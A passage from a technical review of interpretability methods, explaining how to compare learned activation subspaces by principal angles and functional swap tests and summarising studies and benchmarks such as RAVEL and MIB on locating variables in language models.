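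|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (mean squared cosine) | (1/k) Σ σᵢ² | 0.68 | 1 | 0.004 |
| Mean cosine | (1/k) Σ σᵢ | 0.80 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Grassmann distance | √(Σ θᵢ²), in radians | 0.93 | 0 | 6.07 |

The overlap is the easiest to interpret. If the ranks are equal, an overlap of 0.68 means that a random vector from one subspace has, on average, 68 per cent of its squared length inside the other. The Grassmann distance grows with the rank k, and its maximum is √k × π/2, or 6.28 at rank 16. The distance can therefore only be used to compare pairs of the same rank.

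### What counts as a high score

For random subspaces, each squared entry of AᵀB averages 1/d. There are pq entries, so the squared singular values add up to pq/d on average. Dividing by the smaller rank gives the expected overlap:

max(p, q) / d.

Two rank-16 subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space therefore overlap by about 0.004, but a rank-2 and a rank-1,000 subspace overlap by 0.24. In a 768-dimensional space, such as GPT-2 Small's, two rank-16 subspaces overlap by 0.02.

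Scores from different papers can't be compared directly. At rank 16 and width 4,096, a mean cosine of 0.06 is close to chance, while a mean squared cosine of 0.06 is about 15 times the chance level.

Even the correct formula can give too low a baseline, because activations don't fill the space evenly. Suppose two searches stay within the same 200 leading principal components. Random rank-16 subspaces within those components overlap by 16/200, or 0.08, on average, which is about 20 times the chance level for the full space. Random subspaces drawn from the span that the searches could realistically reach give a fairer baseline.

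An overlap score is also easier to interpret when one knows how high it could go. If the same search, run on the same task with two different seeds, finds subspaces that overlap by only 0.6, then an overlap of 0.5 between two tasks is nearly as high as one could expect.

### When angles and behaviour disagree

Two subspaces can reproduce the same behaviour even when they are orthogonal. In the earlier example of an activation that holds the same value twice, (y, y), keeping either coordinate preserves every answer, although the two directions have zero overlap. Another example is the toy network in which a diagonal direction passes the same tests as h₃.

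Two subspaces can also overlap heavily but differ in whether they reproduce the behaviour. Suppose two rank-16 subspaces share 15 directions, and the behaviour depends only on the sixteenth direction of the first. Their overlap is 15/16, or 0.94, yet retaining the first reproduces the behaviour and retaining the second destroys it. The method itself can introduce such shared directions. In the logic study, some early-layer subspaces included two fixed axes for the massive activations. Any two rank-4 subspaces that include the same two axes have an overlap of at least 0.5, whatever their trained directions are.

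A functional comparison avoids both problems. A researcher fits one subspace on task A and another on task B, at the same rank, layer and token positions, then retains each on held-out prompts from both tasks. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Subspace retained | Recovery on task A | Recovery on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on A | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Fitted on B | 0.60 | 0.96 |
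| Fitted on B, second seed | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Here the subspace for A holds nearly everything B needs, but the subspace for B lacks something A needs. An overlap score can't show this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. The second seed shows that the low recovery on A isn't due to an unlucky run. The ranks must match because a larger subspace can transfer better just by keeping more of the activation.

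It is worth repeating the comparison with removal, in case the network holds redundant copies of the information.

### Months, weekdays and ordinary addition

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain sums. For each task, they used DAS to train separate subspaces at the last token position for the starting point, the number of steps and the answer. The best subspaces had 8 directions for months and weekdays, and 14 to 16 for hours and addition.

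They measured overlap by the mean cosine and compared it with 1,000 pairs of random rank-16 subspaces. Around layers 16 to 20, the answer subspaces for different tasks overlapped far more than the random pairs. The subspaces for the starting point and the number of steps also overlapped well above chance just before the multi-layer perceptron in layer 18.

This baseline may be too easy to beat. Each search started inside the principal components that held at least 90 per cent of the variance in its own training data, and similar prompts are likely to share many of those components. The rise around layer 18 is harder to explain by shared components, unless the leading components also become more similar there.

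The functional test is stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues copied activations from sums into questions about months, weekdays and hours. When the activations come from "6+8=", the model should answer a question about months with "February", the second month, because 14 is 2 more than 12. At layer 18, copying produced the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time on all three tasks. For months, it did so about as often as the intact model answers correctly.

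Copying the other way, from month questions into addition problems, showed what the shared directions contain. After a swap from "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14. Swaps from two questions that both had the answer "March", but had sums of 3 and 15, produced different numbers. Over 60 per cent of swaps from month questions gave the expected sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The model had therefore computed an ordinary sum and not yet converted it to a month.

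This also qualifies the earlier account of models adding days by rotating around a circle. Feucht and colleagues found a circle of weekdays at the starting day's token. But at the last token, they could reliably recover one only from layers 22 to 25, after the sum had appeared at layer 18.

The swaps used the combined span of both tasks' subspaces, up to 24 directions for months and addition, so they don't show that either task's subspace would be enough alone. A stricter test would swap only the directions trained on one task while the model performed the other task.

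Two tasks can also use the same subspace but assign different meanings to the same position in it, which angles can't detect. For example, swaps from weekday questions into sums gave numbers consistently 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1.

### Overlap and side effects

If two behaviours share directions, removing one behaviour's subspace might change the other. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested this on five categories of request that models are trained to refuse, including copyrighted material and help with deception. They represented each category by a rank-2 subspace, which they found by applying PCA to the differences between activations under instructions to comply and under instructions to refuse.

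The subspaces looked very similar at first, mainly because they all contained the general choice between refusing and complying. Removing two directions associated with that choice left an average overlap of 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, 0.33 in Mistral-7B and 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B. Random rank-2 subspaces overlapped by about 0.0005, as the formula predicts.

Removing one category's subspace also changed the model's preference for refusing in the other categories, on average by nearly as much as in its own. The overlap between subspaces predicted the size of these side effects poorly. Some pairs with high overlap hardly affected each other, while some with low overlap had strong effects. Among larger models, the correlation between overlap and effect size was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B, which accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation, and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B. Mistral-Small-24B showed a different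 pattern.

Some side effects were also mostly one-way. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests had a large effect on certain other categories, but removing the subspaces for those categories had little effect on deceptive requests. Overlap is symmetric, so it can't predict such differences.

The experiment may also understate how useful overlap could be. Sharma and colleagues calculated overlap after excluding the refuse-or-comply directions, but the subspaces they removed from the model still contained those directions. A closer test would remove exactly the subspaces whose overlap they measured.

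### Fitting the same subspace twice

Comparing methods is of little use if each method gives a different subspace every time. *Fisher-IRG* (Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) measures this variation for two methods that look for directions related to meaning. Both start from a sentence, paraphrases of it, and versions with a changed meaning. The first uses the Fisher matrix to find directions in which the model's predictions are more sensitive around the changed versions than around the paraphrases. The second uses the covariance of the activation differences, without the predictions.

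They fitted each method on different samples of the variants and measured the Grassmann distance between the resulting subspaces, averaged over three layers and ranks of 8, 16 and 32. In seven language models, the average distance was 2.3 to 3.0 for the Fisher method and 2.4 to 3.1 for the covariance method. Random subspaces of these ranks in a 4,096-dimensional space would be about 6.3 apart on average. Both methods are therefore much more repeatable than chance, and the Fisher method's distances are only 2 to 5 per cent smaller than the covariance method's.

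The subspaces are still far from identical. At rank 16, a distance of 2.5 could mean that all the angles are about 36 degrees, or that 13 or 14 directions match exactly and the other two or three are unrelated. Telling these cases apart requires the individual angles.

These results are better than those for Bell's gradient subspaces, which transferred poorly between samples when the estimates used too few texts. But the tasks are not equally hard, because Tanvir and Zhong fitted a separate subspace to the variants of each sentence, whereas Bell looked for a single subspace for ordinary text.

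They also compared the two methods at rank 16. The mean cosine was between 0.056 and 0.071 in the language models, which they interpret as evidence that the methods find systematically different directions. These values are close to chance, which is about 0.053 for a width of 4,096. In Mistral, which has this width, their other distance measure implies an overlap of about 0.004, the same as two random subspaces would give.

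In the three vision models, the mean cosine was 0.065 to 0.080. These models have only 768 coordinates, so random subspaces would give a mean cosine of about 0.12. The two methods' subspaces therefore overlap less than chance, possibly because the predictions are relatively insensitive to the directions in which activations move most.

A functional test favoured the Fisher subspaces. Tanvir and Zhong swapped each subspace's contents between a sentence and its variants, and measured how much the predictions changed when the variant had a new meaning and when it was a paraphrase. In language models, the ratio of the first change to the second was typically 1.2 to 1.4 times as large for the Fisher subspace as for the covariance subspace. This difference is modest, given that the two subspaces have almost nothing in common.

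### Directions that change while their span recurs

Individual directions can differ between seeds even when the subspace is stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied this in the learned directions, or "features", of sparse autoencoders. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random start. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

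About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8 per cent. Masking unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than masking a quarter as many stable ones.

The unstable features of different runs nevertheless spanned much the same space. The leading directions computed from one run's unstable features accounted for nearly as much of a second run's unstable features as the second run's own leading directions did.

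Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by generating data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same points in a plane.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear because the features fill so much of the activation space. Measured by effective rank, the unstable features filled about 60 per cent of it and the stable ones 80 per cent. Even a random subspace filling 60 per cent of the space would contain, on average, 60 per cent of any feature's squared length. Agreement between seeds is therefore more informative for the first few directions than for the whole span.

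In a control that repeated the experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few features were stable across seeds, although a language model could still write plausible descriptions of many of the features. Reproducibility across seeds therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, while plausible descriptions could not.

The same caution applies to a trained subspace of rank 2 or more. Its columns may look unrelated across seeds even if the subspace is identical, so a researcher should compare projections or principal angles before concluding that the search is unstable. Labelling individual columns requires separate evidence.

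### RAVEL

Comparing methods fairly requires the same network, prompts and score for all of them. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of this kind, tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity, such as the continent a city is in, from its other attributes.

Suppose a method proposes a subspace for "continent". If we swap in that subspace's value from a prompt about Tokyo, the model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is the share of such swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the Iso score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged. The final score is their average.

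Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. One test set held out entities and the other held out prompt wordings:

| What the swap replaces | Score, new entities | Score, new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace from an adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
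| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected neurons, trained on both scores | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS subspace, trained on both scores | 60.1 | 65.6 |

"Neurons" here means single coordinates of the activation. A learned mask determined which ones to swap. For principal components and autoencoder features, a linear classifier identified those that best predicted the attribute.

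The benchmark uses only prompts that the model answers correctly, so a swap that did nothing would get an Iso score of 100 and a Cause score of about 0, for an average of about 50. Principal components and autoencoder features scored below this baseline, and selected neurons barely exceeded it on new entities. DAS clearly exceeded it, but not by a wide margin until Huang and colleagues added a second training loss that penalised changes to other attributes.

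Ordinary DAS is trained only to change the target attribute, so its training doesn't penalise a subspace that also contains other attributes. Swapping the subspace it found for any one attribute of a city also tended to change the continent and time zone. Even the version trained on both scores couldn't fully separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had difficulty with these pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes partly from how the model stores them.

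### MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to more tasks and models. In one of the benchmark's two tracks, researchers submit the location of a variable, and the benchmark scores it by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The tasks include multiple-choice questions, two-digit addition and part of RAVEL. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

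The table gives IIA in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected principal components | Selected autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, simple questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
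| Answer letter, science questions | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| City's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City's language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

DAS has the highest average in every row. This is partly expected, because DAS is the only method here that learns its directions from the kind of swap that the benchmark scores. The other methods start with fixed directions and learn only which to select. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as a standard for methods that find directions without knowing the variable.

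The size of the advantage varies. For the position of the answer in science questions, selected principal components came within 2 points of DAS. In the simple questions, they were 24 points behind, perhaps because they were computed from only about 100 examples. The logic study left open whether principal components chosen for their effect would do as well as trained directions. For some variables they nearly do, at least when there is enough data.

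Autoencoder features did no better than neurons in any row, even though they are meant to be more meaningful units. The benchmark used publicly available autoencoders, and others might do better, but these results give little reason to search autoencoder features by default when the variable is already known.

Some of the scores are weak evidence about the methods. Replacing the whole activation transferred the answer letter perfectly at the best layer, so a method can score perfectly there without isolating a variable. On the city tasks, half the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no effect would score about 50, which is close to the DAS average of 58 for country.

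A low score can also mean that the hypothesis is wrong. No method found a convincing carry variable, and in Gemma-2-2B all of them scored at chance. Yet Feucht and colleagues later controlled the sum in Llama-3.1-8B with an IIA of 97 per cent, using 16 directions. They also found that the model computes sums from several periodic components. A network that adds this way may have no separate carry to find, so better search methods might not raise the score.

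### What these benchmarks leave out

RAVEL and this track of MIB measure control over variables that researchers specify in advance. They don't test whether a subspace reproduces a whole behaviour when everything else is replaced. A subspace can pass either kind of test and fail the other, as the price task showed.

Both benchmarks also exclude prompts that the model answers incorrectly, so a method gets no credit for reproducing the model's mistakes. A learned mask can select any number of coordinates, so accuracy alone doesn't show which method needs the lowest rank. The results are a good reason to try DAS first when locating a known variable. Neither benchmark includes the minimal viable subspace method, so the results don't show how DAS compares with it.

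MIB's other track comes closer to a retention test. It evaluates circuits by replacing everything outside them with values from another input. The score f is similar to recovery, with 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the intact model. Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the connections, and estimate the area between the resulting curve and 1:

∫ |1 − f(s)| ds,

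where s is the circuit's size as a share of the whole. A perfect method scores 0. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods 0.02 to 0.03. The score penalises a circuit that exaggerates the behaviour as well as one that loses it, and it doesn't depend on a threshold for an acceptable size.

The same calculation would work for subspaces, with rank in place of circuit size, but it would need a finer scale. In a model of width 4,096, the smallest size of 0.1 per cent is about four directions, so the rank-2 logic subspace in Qwen3-8B would already pass at that size. A benchmark for such subspaces would have to start at rank 1 and space the ranks logarithmically.
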